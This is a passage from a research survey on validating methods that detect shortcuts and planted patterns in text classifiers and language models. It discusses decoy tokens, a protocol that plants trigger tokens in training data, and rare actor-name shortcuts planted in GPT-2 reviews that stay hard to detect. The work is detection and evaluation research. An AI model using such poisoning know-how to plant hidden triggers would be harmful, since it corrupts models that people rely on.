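A rare decoy with a strong bias scores higher than a common one with a weak bias, so it is more likely to pass the filter.

This calculation also shows a problem with the test, because the scores would be the same if the model ignored the decoys and classified every text by its content. The decoys would still co-occur with the labels. Only the insertion step tests whether the model uses them, and on the original MultiRC data it removed just 3 of 130 candidates. DISCO's 100% detection rate on MultiRC could therefore come mostly from co-occurrence. A good control would be to run DISCO on the same contaminated texts with a model trained without decoys, where it should return no decoys.

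The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the decoys affected the models. Its abstract mentions an 18.8% regression in performance, but the main text describes the effect on test performance as minimal. Because the test texts contained no decoys, a large drop would suggest that the models had relied on the decoys and learned less about the content. A minimal drop could mean that they ignored the decoys, or that they learned both the decoys and the content. The 18.8% may come from one setting, which the abstract doesn't identify. Testing each model on the same texts with and without decoys would show directly how much it relied on them.

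### Checking that the model learned the shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol that largely solves this problem. They evaluate attribution methods rather than pattern miners, but the same steps would work for both:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a word that determines the label.
2. Add texts with the shortcut to a real dataset, and build a test set in which every text has it.
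3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model has learned the shortcut.
5. Rank the words in each test text with the attribution method.
6. Measure how close the shortcut words are to the top.

The check requires the model trained on mixed data to score nearly 100% on the special test set and the model trained on the original data to do no better than chance. These results show that the first model uses the shortcut and that nothing else in the texts reveals the label.

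The researchers tried three types of shortcut, using special tokens that don't occur in the original data. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The texts with shortcuts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens by itself into some ordinary texts, so that its presence alone wouldn't be enough to predict the label.

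Precision here is the share of the top k words that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. The table shows each method's precision on IMDB film reviews, with one of the better settings for that method.

| Model | Attribution method | One token | Token with a companion | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | size of gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
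| LSTM | integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT | gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Every method found the single token in the LSTM, but none reliably found both tokens of a pair. The size of the gradient was the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. Small choices also mattered. For BERT, changing the baseline of integrated gradients from the mask token to the padding token lowered the precision for single tokens from 0.99 to 0.28.

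A precision of 0.5 on a pair can mean that the method always finds one token and never the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find both tokens. On toxic comments, two ways of summarizing the LSTM's gradients had similar precision for ordered pairs (0.56 and 0.60), but the average depth was 13 words for one and 21 for the other. Adding up attributions over a corpus could make the problem worse, because the missed token would rank low in text after text.

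The protocol may also help explain DISCO's weak result on SST-2. Both models that Bastings and colleagues tested learned all three shortcuts on that dataset almost perfectly, so its short sentences don't prevent a model from learning a planted pattern. That makes it somewhat more likely that DISCO missed decoys the model had learned. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the shortcuts in the protocol always gave the right label, while a decoy did so at most 90% of the time.

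### Much rarer shortcuts

A shortcut that always works and appears in a sixth of the training data is easy to verify but unlike most natural shortcuts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted much weaker shortcuts by inserting one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on about 25,000 reviews.

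When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the reviews (about 72), inserting the wrong name lowered accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. At 1%, the model relied on the names almost completely. A name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews, with 80% of those in its usual class, still lowered accuracy by four points.

A miner would have great trouble finding that last name. It would occur in about 25 reviews, 20 of them in the same class. That would be fairly strong evidence if this were the only word tested (p ≈ 0.002), but it is far too weak to pass a Bonferroni correction for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. At the 80% contamination rate in DISCO's test, a decoy pair would appear in 800 times as many reviews.

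Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods scored the planted name higher than a random name. LIME and a new method that traces the model's attention heads separated the names better than integrated gradients did. The new method also took far less computation than LIME, because it runs the model once per text instead of 3,000 times. This test is easier than mining because the researchers already knew which names to compare.

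### From planted patterns to natural ones

The studies mostly agree that frequent words with a strong link to one label are easy to find and that longer or rarer patterns are much harder. They disagree about how good particular miners are. Premise's strict F1 was above 0.92 on the Treebank sentences but 0.37 on the emails. The patterns planted in the Treebank sentences combined words that never otherwise occurred together, whereas the phrases planted in the emails contained words such as "I" and "you", which also occurred in many other sentences. Natural patterns are probably more like those in the emails. Subgroup discovery did poorly on Premise's artificial tables but did best on the rare words in the film reviews, so a miner's rank depends a lot on what the researchers plant.

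Pope and colleagues compare planted and real changes more directly. They planted 36 personas by adding instructions to a model's prompt, then applied their method for describing how two models differ. In every run, at least one description matched the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. The table compares these results with those for real changes to other models, using similar prompts. The AUC measures how well the accepted descriptions distinguish the two models' answers.

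| Change | Descriptions that passed the test | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| planted persona | 99% | 0.94 |
| retraining on another model's reasoning | 80% | 0.74 |
| editing ten facts | 30% | 0.63 |
| removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0% | – |

Removing knowledge of Harry Potter may not change a model's descriptions of its personality, so the last row isn't necessarily a failure. Prompts to complete factual texts did reveal some differences, with an average AUC of 0.59. But a method that finds every planted persona could still miss many real changes, because these are much subtler than the planted personas.

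Natural patterns also vary in their wording, while a decoy's wording never changes. For example, a model that can't count will fail on both "how many" and "what number of". Natural patterns also tend to appear with other clues, as "because he's" does with "dull", and a miner has to separate their effects. A decoy such as "acceptable retrieval conditional" doesn't appear in real complaints about films, so it has no usual accompanying words to cause the same confusion.

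Researchers could make planted tests more informative by varying the wording, lowering the frequency until the miner fails, and checking each time that the model has learned the pattern. They can also use natural differences that a program can count. For example, Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1% between two versions of Gemini. The increase in mathematical notation was explicit in the autoencoder method's output but only implied in the language-model method's output, which described the older version as lacking advanced formatting. Such checks only cover differences that somebody has thought to count.
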